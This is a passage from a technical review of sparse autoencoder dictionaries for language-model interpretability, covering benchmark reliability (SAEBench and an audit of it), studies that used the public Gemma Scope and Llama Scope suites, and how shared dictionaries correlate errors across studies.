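An interpretability score usually measures how often a language model correctly predicts, from a latent's description, which passages in a mixed set make the latent fire. The choice of passages determines which errors the score can detect. Llama Scope used only the passages that made each latent fire most strongly, so the label "Brexit" could look right for a latent that also fires weakly on all other referendums. SAEBench samples passages across the range of firing strengths and adds random ones, which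 should expose this kind of error.

McDougall and colleagues don't say whether the passages they use to show a feature firing are its strongest activations or a broader sample. The test text resembles Gemma 3's pretraining data, and the scores they show are for residual-stream dictionaries of the 1B base model. Those scores may not apply to dictionaries for the larger or chat-tuned models.

None of these procedures is likely to detect absorption. Suppose a concept appears in 1 percent of passages and its latent misses 15 percent of them. About 0.15 percent of the passages where the latent doesn't fire then contain the concept. A test with 50 passages where the latent fires and 50 random passages where it doesn't would include a miss about 7 percent of the time, and one miss would lower the score by one percentage point. To find the misses, a researcher has to choose passages that contain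 the concept, regardless of whether the latent fires, for example by listing words that start with S.

### SAEs trained on random models

A good description also doesn't show that the language model learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared these versions of each model:

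- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its initial random weights
- the trained model with random numbers of the same mean and variance in place of its weights, either with or without replacing the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token)
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

For each SAE, they scored the descriptions of 100 latents. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance. The difference between the two versions was clearer in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues also found in 2023 that such scores distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

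The control suggests an explanation. A random network still gives the word "short" a similar activation each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and a language model can easily describe that latent. Fresh noise at every token removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

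The experiment doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues say that some clearly come from learned computation. They used newly trained SAEs, not the public suites. But a well-described latent that fires on only one word is weak evidence about what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for a random GPT-2 suggest that stability across seeds may be a better sign.

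### The tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench because reconstruction and sparsity are poor guides to practical use. It has eight measures in four groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing, absorption |
| Interpretability | Description scores |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered, a rescaled form of delta LM loss |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL, unlearning, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) |

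The disentanglement tests change latents and measure the effect. RAVEL tests whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people in Paris speak French. The unlearning test suppresses latents tied to biology, then checks whether the model gets worse at questions about hazardous biology but not at questions on other subjects.

SCR and TPP set latents to zero and measure the effect on classifiers instead of on the model's answers. In SCR, the test with professors and nurses described earlier, the goal is to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. TPP trains a probe for each of several professions, removes the latents most important to one probe, and measures how much more that probe degrades than the others.

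Other methods beat SAEs on several of the tests in SAEBench, so an SAE that ranks high there may still not be the best tool for the task. The tests that need labels involve few concepts, so they cover only a small part of each dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score.

### Dictionaries with random parts

If these scores measured learned features, an SAE with random parts should score much worse than a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at random values. In a third variant, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

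This third variant scored close to ordinary SAEs. With BatchTopK, its description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and it matched or beat the ordinary SAE on RAVEL. With JumpReLU, it explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores can't be used to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

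The latents could still learn a lot under this restriction, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Freezing the decoder completely did more damage, cutting explained variance to 58 percent and the RAVEL score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But accuracy on one-latent probing was 0.70 for both SAEs at an L0 of 225.

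*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit of SAEBench, helps explain why probing is so insensitive to the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of the canonical 16K Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each latent fired exactly as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Chanin also tested a version with random weights and the same L0 as the original. The table gives their scores on a reduced version of the benchmark.

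| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and description scores depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder doesn't affect them. They also miss subtler faults in a direction, such as the negative "Harry Potter" component in a latent for French poetry. Reconstruction error would expose a complete shuffle, but mixing features in this way can lower it. A user who plans to steer with a latent therefore needs evidence from an intervention test such as RAVEL. The SAEBench version of RAVEL works only for Gemma 2 2B, so Llama Scope's users can't run it without building new datasets.

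An SAE with random weights also gives a baseline for the probing scores. It is right 74 percent of the time on these tasks, while random guessing would be right half the time. A trained SAE that scores 75 percent may therefore have learned very little about the tested concepts.

### How reliable the benchmark is

The audit covers six SAEBench tests, including a newer version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same 65K Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the test's random seed. The last column below shows the smallest score difference between two dictionaries, each tested once, that is reliable at the 95 percent level.

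| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the required difference is almost as large as the score itself. Even when noise is low, which dictionary scores better can depend on the choice of tasks. The 16K Gemma Scope dictionary averages 0.756 on the five-dataset probing test, clearly above the 65K dictionary's 0.722, but both average 0.763 on the 113-dataset version.

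The second part of the audit compares scores with true quality for 35 SAEs of five designs. It uses artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, whose 16,384 features are known. One measure of true quality is how closely the latents' directions match the features. Probing scores rose with this measure on tasks that mixed features the SAEs could be expected to learn with features they could not (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But when probes used 16 latents to detect single features that the SAEs should have learned, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their quality varied widely, with average similarity between latents and features ranging from 0.56 to 0.79.

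TPP scores with 10 latents had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions. SCR scores with 10 latents had a correlation of 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores.

In the third part, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training continued, and SCR scores with 10 latents also fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin takes this as evidence that the tests are faulty. It could also mean that training makes some concepts harder to isolate, since absorption lowers the training loss. SCR's failure on the perfect dictionary is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what training does.

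A harder test compared four variants of Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. If a release paper compares similar designs with one run each, the chosen recipe may therefore have won by chance.

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. This weakens the earlier finding that wider Gemma Scope dictionaries are worse at removing gender, because that finding came from SCR. The evidence that wider dictionaries have more absorption comes from separate measurements, but the audit did not measure how noisy the absorption test is. It left that test out because the test diagnoses one flaw rather than overall quality.

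The audit's training comparisons use only Gemma 2 2B, and its artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways. When Chanin varied the artificial data, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This is a good reason to distrust SCR, but it also shows that results from one artificial dataset may not hold for another. Chanin is a co-author of both SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, so an audit by another group with different data would be valuable.

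### What a user can infer from a good score

Low reconstruction error supports using the whole reconstruction on similar text. A good probing score shows that some latents detect the tested concepts, and a good description score shows that labels usually match when randomly chosen latents fire. But most studies rely on a few latents that the researcher chose. SAEBench scores the descriptions of 1,000 latents by default, so a given latent in a 65K dictionary has about a 1.5 percent chance of being scored.

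A small test of the chosen latent is more informative than published quality scores. For a court-citation latent, a researcher could find 200 citations by searching for their standard format and count how many make the latent fire. If 170 do, its recall on citations of this kind is 85 percent, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. The researcher can then compare this with a linear probe's recall at a similar false-positive rate to learn whether the dictionary is responsible for the missed citations.

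## What happened in studies that used the released dictionaries

To document an inherited flaw, someone has to show that it changed a result, for example by repeating the analysis with another dictionary or with a linear probe. Few published studies do this. Most of the useful cases come from studies that compare SAEs with simpler methods, where a flaw lowers the SAE's score. In a study that uses an SAE to learn about a language model, the same flaw could lead to a false claim about the model.

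### Detecting concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16K, 131K and 1M latents, choosing the highest L0 available at each width. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. As baselines, they used five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including a linear probe.

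They measured each classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. To test whether researchers would benefit from having SAE classifiers as an extra option, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, with and without SAE classifiers among the options, and recorded its AUC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers to the options lowered the average test AUC slightly. SAE classifiers gave no average benefit with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

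Kantamneni and colleagues got the same result on Llama-3.1-8B with a Llama Scope dictionary, so one bad file or one laboratory's recipe probably doesn't explain it. A flaw in the method could, but so could the task. They acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly, in which case the result would not be evidence of a flaw.

Gemma Scope dictionaries with lower L0 (sparser ones) gave worse classifiers, while width made almost no difference. This is evidence of a recipe flaw in the sparser dictionaries, but it can't explain the main result, which used the densest ones.

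One test was to detect the phrase "living room", with English training examples and French test examples. Latent 122774 in a 131K dictionary had an AUC of 0.99 on the English text but only 0.64 on the French translations. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

The cause of this gap is unknown. Gemma Scope's mostly English training text may be responsible, or the dictionary may have a separate latent for the French phrase, or another seed might have produced a latent that covers both languages. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat this test on Llama Scope. They checked whether irrelevant latents were misleading the classifier, but removing those latents raised its French AUC by only 0.024.

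The released dictionaries also helped researchers find errors in a dataset. A latent in the 1M dictionary fires on ungrammatical text, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25 percent of the labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe. The probe could also have revealed the errors, though, since many of the sentences where it confidently disagreed with the label were ungrammatical too.

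A weak baseline can make a dictionary look better than it is. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE classifiers use latents from every token but gave the baselines only the last token, the SAE classifiers outperformed the baselines on 19.6 percent of tasks. Adding a baseline that also used every token cut that share to 8.7 percent.

### Detecting harmful requests

The 2025 post in which Smith and colleagues proposed their frequency penalty also describes classifiers they trained at layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's refusal. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on these examples, and the best single latent from Gemma Scope did worse. Classifiers with five or more latents were almost perfect on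 familiar examples but usually did slightly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues suspected the cause was that the dictionaries' training text lacked real conversations. They finetuned the dictionaries on the chat model's responses, and the best single latents improved significantly. Training dictionaries from scratch on such data worked about as well. This is good evidence of a flaw in the training recipe, since the language model and the task stayed the same while the dictionary's training changed.

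The new dictionaries still didn't match the linear probe, partly because of reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues measured the effect of this error by training the same kind of probe on the reconstructions instead of the activations. With Gemma Scope, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test examples and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With a finetuned dictionary, it fell by 0.039 on unfamiliar examples. A researcher who tested only familiar examples could easily have concluded that the reconstructions preserved everything relevant.

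The team became less enthusiastic about SAE research after this project, though they say the harmful-request results alone would not have changed their priorities. In the comments on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what the results imply about SAEs. He argued that classifiers on a few latents might not generalise better than linear probes even if the SAE were perfect. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, so a negative result would show a limit of interpretability in general. He would consider the test fairer if people used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use.

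The team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a persuasive reason not to draw conclusions from the gap alone, and the post itself expresses doubt that even an ideal SAE should win. But the objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, because a perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, and a probe on its reconstructions would perform as well as one on the originals. The improvement from chat data is also a difference between dictionaries, so a general limit of interpretability can't explain it.

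SAEs also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a classifier could succeed by detecting questions instead of harm. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate how useful the SAEs were.

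### Steering and the choice of latents

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model write about a given concept. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of four layers in the chat-tuned Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that fails on one scores poorly overall.

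SAEs did badly at steering, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute to the choice of latents in their reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. A latent's description usually summarises the text that makes it fire, but adding its direction to the model's activations may not make the model write about the same thing. For example, latent 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary", but strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary".

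Arad and colleagues therefore gave each latent an output score. They list the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, steer the model with the latent on a neutral prompt, and measure how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. The table shows results for the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a form of finetuning that takes little compute. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from examples, and difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

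| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but their repeat without any filter already scored much higher than the original. That increase accounts for about three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 and about 30 percent at layer 20. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain it. The filtered average also covers only the latents that pass the filter, whereas the baselines' averages cover all the concepts. The concepts left after filtering might be easier for every method.

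Even so, selecting latents by output score helps. In a separate experiment with randomly chosen latents, filtering them by output score roughly doubled how often the steered model produced the intended tokens. Removing the same number of latents at random had no significant effect. The dictionary was the same throughout, so a poor choice of latents caused part of the failure.

Errors in the published descriptions may have caused another part of the gap between the latents and the trained baselines. If a description is wrong, the benchmark scores the latent on producing a concept it doesn't represent, whereas the baselines learn from examples written for that description. When Kantamneni and colleagues generated new descriptions for their best latents, they found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

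Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published descriptions with labels based on the tags on Stack Exchange posts. A latent receives the label "baseball", for example, if it fires often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the best matches that also had a high enough output score, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. With these changes, Gemma Scope came close to LoRA but not to prompting. Because they changed the labels, the selection and the concepts together, the result doesn't show how much the old descriptions had hurt performance.

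They also point out that Wu and colleagues used high-L0 dictionaries because those were the ones with descriptions on Neuronpedia. Their own experiments suggest that both sparse and dense Gemma Scope dictionaries can steer well, so this inherited choice may not have mattered much.

Feature splitting may also make steering with a single latent less effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. Latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well, so the paper recommends adding split latents to the selection.

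Researchers choose the selection rule when they design a study, so a bad rule is not an inherited flaw. A wrong description does come with the release, but researchers can replace it without changing the weights. The cause of the remaining gap to prompting is unknown. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because these models were trained to follow instructions.

### Results repeated on other dictionaries

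Some findings have held up on a second suite of dictionaries. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, changes Qwen3-1.7B. Using Qwen-Scope dictionaries at layers 14 and 22, they recorded which pairs of latents were strongly active together on 500 texts and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. Finetuning replaced about 300 of these pairs, while two finetuned models that differed only in random seed differed by about 185.

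The effect also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, where the finetuned models were much further from the original than from each other. In another comparison, Chen and colleagues detected the effect even with a random dictionary. The finding therefore doesn't depend on flaws in the Qwen-Scope files, but it is also weak evidence about which concepts changed.

The same paper has a clear example of a result caused by a recipe flaw in the dictionary. Chen and colleagues found an apparent scaling law in how concentrated the connections were, but it disappeared when they controlled for dictionary width. They also withdrew a claim about longer preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, for a reason unrelated to SAEs. They had built some of the graphs on a different type of graphics processor, and this alone changed the graphs enough to explain the pattern.

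In its main study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses 16K Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with an L0 of 10 to 20 to test how well labels hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings. The main pattern persisted with other widths and L0 values on Gemma 3 27B, and the qualitative result also appeared with Llama Scope. The low L0 of the original dictionaries is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

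*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* had more mixed results. The main experiments used a 65K dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to compare collections of text, and the repeat used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma dictionaries could still group news articles by different properties, but they were notably worse at finding known differences between collections. The 65K dictionary did better than the 16K one, which suggests that width matters. But the two sets of experiments also used language models of very different sizes, so the dictionaries may not be responsible for most of the decline.

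In one case, no latent in the Gemma dictionary had "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label. The dictionary may still have had a suitable latent with a bad label, which researchers could have checked by training a classifier on Croatian text.

| Result | Dictionaries compared | Level of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SAE classifiers don't beat the baselines | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | Undetermined, but unlikely to be the file |
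| "Living room" latent misses French | None | Undetermined |
| Single latents detect harmful requests poorly | Gemma Scope and versions trained on chat data | Recipe in part, the rest undetermined |
| Gemma Scope steers worse than prompting | None with the same latents and labels | Selection and possibly labels, the rest undetermined |
| Apparent scaling law in Chen and colleagues | Different widths | Recipe |
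| Weaker text analysis with Gemma Scope | Llama 3.3 70B SAE, Gemma Scope 16K and 65K | Undetermined |

Only the harmful-request result and the scaling law provide good evidence about the level at which a flaw arises, and both suggest the recipe. None of the comparisons changes only the SAE's random seed, so none can identify a file flaw. There may be more cases in the literature. Inherited flaws could be common, but these studies lack the comparisons needed to show it.

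### A finetuning study on Gemma Scope 2

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, uses the new suite to draw conclusions about a language model. He finetuned separate copies of the chat-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical reasoning, mathematics, safety and the use of software tools. He then compared each copy with the original, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of three widths. The paper has three main conclusions:

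- Finetuning changes the latents much more than it changes the raw activations.
- It disrupts features that have nothing to do with the task.
- Safety training mostly affects early layers, unlike the other tasks.

For the first conclusion, Chopra measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after finetuning. After training on logical reasoning, the activations at layer 22 had a similarity of 0.960, but the latents' strengths in the 262K dictionary had a similarity of only 0.557. Dead latents can't have caused this gap, because a latent that stays at zero doesn't affect the cosine similarity. The gap appeared at all three widths.

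But thresholds can produce such a gap even when the activations barely change. In the toy JumpReLU dictionary from the first section, the activation (3, 5) gives the strengths 3, 5 and 0, because latent C falls just below its threshold of 6. If finetuning moves the activation to (3.2, 5.2), C fires and the strengths become 3.2, 5.2 and 6.08. The cosine similarity is 0.9999 between the two activations but only 0.71 between the two sets of strengths. The measured difference would therefore still be correct, but it isn't evidence of a large hidden change in meaning. A random change of the same size, or a random dictionary, would have been a useful control.

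The second conclusion relies on sorting the most disrupted latents into categories by their Neuronpedia descriptions. At layer 22, code was the largest category in both the mathematics model (5 of 20 selected latents, or 25 percent) and the logical reasoning model (4 of 10, or 40 percent). A reader can't tell whether this is more than expected without knowing how many of the dictionary's other latents would count as code.

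Absorption could also make a relevant change look irrelevant. If finetuning affected the general feature "starts with S", the latent for "short" might switch on or off and be classified as trivia. Wider dictionaries tend to have more absorption, so if absorption were the main cause, trivia should increase with width. Chopra found the opposite at layer 22 for the tool-use model, where trivia fell from 17 of 40 latents in the 16K dictionary to 6 of 50 in the 262K one. Absorption is therefore probably not the main cause there, but the size of the effect depends on the recipe.

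Reconstruction error is a further problem for this conclusion. If finetuning creates features that the dictionary lacks, they will mostly end up in the error term, and the ranking of categories will leave them out. Chopra does not report the reconstruction error for the finetuned models. Chen and colleagues checked it in their study and found that Qwen-Scope reconstructed the original and finetuned activations equally well. Chopra also reports no checks for dead latents or absorption, and no repeat with another suite, L0 or SAE seed.

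The conclusion about safety has a problem that would remain with any dictionary. Chopra counts 30 disrupted latents for safety at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task has more at layer 7 than at layer 22. To get these counts, he finds the main directions in which finetuning moved the activations and shifts the original activations along each one. If a direction switches unusually many latents on or off, he calls it an outlier and selects its 10 most affected latents. Every published total is exactly 10 times the number of outlier directions, so the safety counts show only that there were three outlier directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

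The three directions at layer 7 may not be outliers. An outlier must be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and at most 4 in 13 values can be that far above their average, so three outliers would require at least 10 directions. But Chopra keeps only enough directions to explain 90 percent of the variance, and at layer 7 of the safety model the first explains 89.3 percent. He probably kept only three, in which case none could pass the threshold. When none passes, his procedure selects the top five, which here would mean all three.

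This would also explain why he found three directions at every width. The number of directions he keeps depends on the activations, not the SAE, so repeating the analysis with other dictionaries could not have exposed the problem.

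## Whether studies that share a dictionary err together

If studies rarely repeat a result on a second dictionary, a flaw in one popular file could mislead many of them in the same way. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Many studies rest on a few dictionaries.
2. The flaws of those dictionaries are fixed in the released files.
3. The flaws affect the claims that the studies make.
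4. The studies seldom check their claims against anything independent of the dictionary.

If all four are true, agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of sources with dependent errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent sources, and that the value of adding another source can fall quickly as the group grows.

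### How well the premises hold

Studies probably rely heavily on a few suites, although nobody has counted how many do. Two studies that use different layers of Gemma Scope share its training recipe, and reportedly its random seed, but none of the weights. However, defaults such as SAELens's canonical list and Neuronpedia's labels push users toward the same files. Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues all tested Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B or its chat-tuned version.

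The weights in a released file are fixed, but users can modify their own copy. Smith and colleagues finetuned Gemma Scope dictionaries on chat data, which closed about half the gap between them and linear probes in detecting harmful requests. The second premise therefore holds only for people who use the files as released.

The third premise is the weakest as a general statement. Two studies that count S words with latent 6510 will both miss "short", but that error shouldn't affect a study that steers with a chess latent from the same file. Claims that the model lacks a concept are the most vulnerable to the dictionary's flaws, because a researcher can wrongly reach that conclusion when the relevant latent is dead or absorbed, or was never learned in training.

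Some studies check their results independently. Those that compare SAEs with linear probes do so by design, and a few studies of language models repeated their main result on a second suite. Retraining the same dictionary with a new seed seems to be much rarer. The claim that studies "seldom" check is a guess until someone samples the literature.

### The effective number of studies

A formula from survey statistics makes the conclusion precise. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two studies have correlation r. The average of the n estimates then has the variance

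s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent studies has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses this formula and credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. The table shows some values.

| Error correlation r | 10 studies | 40 studies | 100 studies | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
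| 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 28.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Forty studies count as about 8 independent ones if r is 0.1 and about 3 if r is 0.3. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.3 even a thousand studies would count as fewer than four. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language models that judge text.

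In the simplest case, each study's error is the sum of a part that comes from the dictionary, which is the same in every study, and a part specific to that study, such as sampling noise. The correlation r is then the dictionary's share of the error variance. A value of 0.3 would mean that the dictionary causes 30 percent of the variance.

Nobody seems to have measured r for studies that use released SAEs, so 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrations. Kohli measured it in a different field, using nine language models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models, but a second calculation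 that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same result.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Agreement was still good evidence, but much weaker than simply counting the models would suggest. The 0.39 figure doesn't apply to SAE studies, which differ in both their questions and their methods.

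Measuring r requires known answers, which exist for labeled concepts such as first letters but not for most claims about the inside of a language model. Where answers are known, a group could run the same analyses on a released dictionary and on several retrained copies, then measure how much of the error variance comes from differences between the files. Varying only the seed would capture only the correlation caused by file flaws. To include recipe flaws, the group would have to vary the recipe too.

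The formula also assumes that the studies estimate the same quantity, which forty studies with different questions do not. For such studies, sharing a dictionary changes how errors cluster but not the average number of errors. Suppose each study has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so that on average four of the forty are wrong. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of that number is 1.9. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 6.8. In that case, few of the studies would usually be wrong, but occasionally many would be.

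Evidence against SAEs needs the same discount. Smith and colleagues became less enthusiastic about SAEs partly because several other projects had found negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. Smith and colleagues used Gemma Scope, and so did at least two of those projects, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. At r = 0.3, three such results count as about 1.9 independent ones. The discount may be smaller, though, because the three tasks are quite different and Kantamneni and colleagues also got their result with Llama Scope.

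### The case for shared dictionaries

A study of legal text and a study of spelling may load the same dictionary but depend on separate latents, which can be wrong in unrelated ways. This suggests that the average r over the whole literature is low, but r could still be high for one type of claim. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* distinguishes judges that fail together in general from judges that fail together on a vulnerable subgroup. Absorption resembles the second case, since studies that use latent 6510 may have nearly independent errors on most words but identical errors on "short".

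Causal tests and probes can remove the dependence entirely. If steering with a latent reliably makes a model write in Chinese, that effect is real regardless of how the researcher found the direction. A linear probe on the raw activations doesn't use the dictionary. Studies that include such tests deserve more weight than the formula would give them.

But the protection covers only some of a study's claims. Because of splitting and absorption, neither steering nor ablation can show that a latent covers every case of a concept. Even a probe may not be independent if its training labels come from the dictionary. For example, if a probe for "legal text" is trained with a certain latent's firing as the label, legal passages that the latent misses will be labeled as non-legal, and the probe will be trained to miss them too.

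Another objection is that separately trained SAEs would also share flaws. Absorption, for example, would still appear in every dictionary if each team trained its own, so sharing files can't be the cause. To see how much this matters in the formula, suppose the errors of two studies have a correlation of 0.3 if they use the same file and 0.1 if they use different SAEs.

| How 40 studies use dictionaries | Effective number |
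|---|---|
| All use one file | 3.1 |
| Ten studies use each of four files | 6.0 |
| Each uses its own SAE | 8.2 |
| Independent methods | 40 |

With these invented numbers, giving each study its own dictionary would raise the effective number of studies only from about 3 to about 8, because most of the loss would come from using SAEs at all.

Sharing also has benefits that the formula leaves out. The "common language" that He and colleagues hoped for makes results easier to compare. If two studies of the same language model use the same file and disagree, the weights can't be the reason. The difference between two estimates has variance 2s²(1 − r), so at r = 0.3 the variance is 30 percent smaller than for independent studies. A shared error stays in an average but can cancel in a comparison, though only if it affects both sides equally. That may not be true when a researcher compares a language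 model with a finetuned copy.

One audit of a public file can also inform everyone who uses it. Chanin and colleagues put their absorption results in an online explorer, so anyone who had used one of the Gemma Scope files they tested could look up how it handles first letters. If forty teams had each trained a private dictionary, checking them all would have taken forty audits, most of which would probably never have happened.

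Finally, many studies would not exist without the releases. McDougall and colleagues say they were encouraged to make their second suite by the research that the first made possible. Under the formula's assumptions, an extra study never reduces the effective number, so forty studies on one file provide more evidence than two independent ones, even at r = 0.3. Sharing would reduce the total evidence only if, without it, at least four teams would have produced results with independent errors. The main danger is that readers will count the forty studies as forty independent ones.

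### What independent checks cost

As in the swap test, the right check depends on the level of the flaw. Only methods other than SAEs can address a flaw in the SAE method itself.

| Check | Flaws it can reveal | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Another file from the same suite | Some recipe flaws | A download |
| Retraining with new seeds | File flaws | One training run per seed |
| A suite from another group | File and recipe flaws | A download, and usually a second language model |
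| Retraining with other recipes | File and recipe flaws | Several runs per recipe |
| Linear probe on raw activations | Flaws at all three levels, for one concept | Labeled examples and very little computation |

Many groups can manage one retraining run, since a single data-centre graphics processor can be enough, but one run may not settle the question. If half of all runs learn a certain latent, a single new run will miss it half the time, while five new runs will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time.

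New seeds matter most for studies that rely on one or a few latents. A modest number of seeds is probably enough, since the share of unstable latents in the combined dictionary fell quickly when Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from more SAEs.

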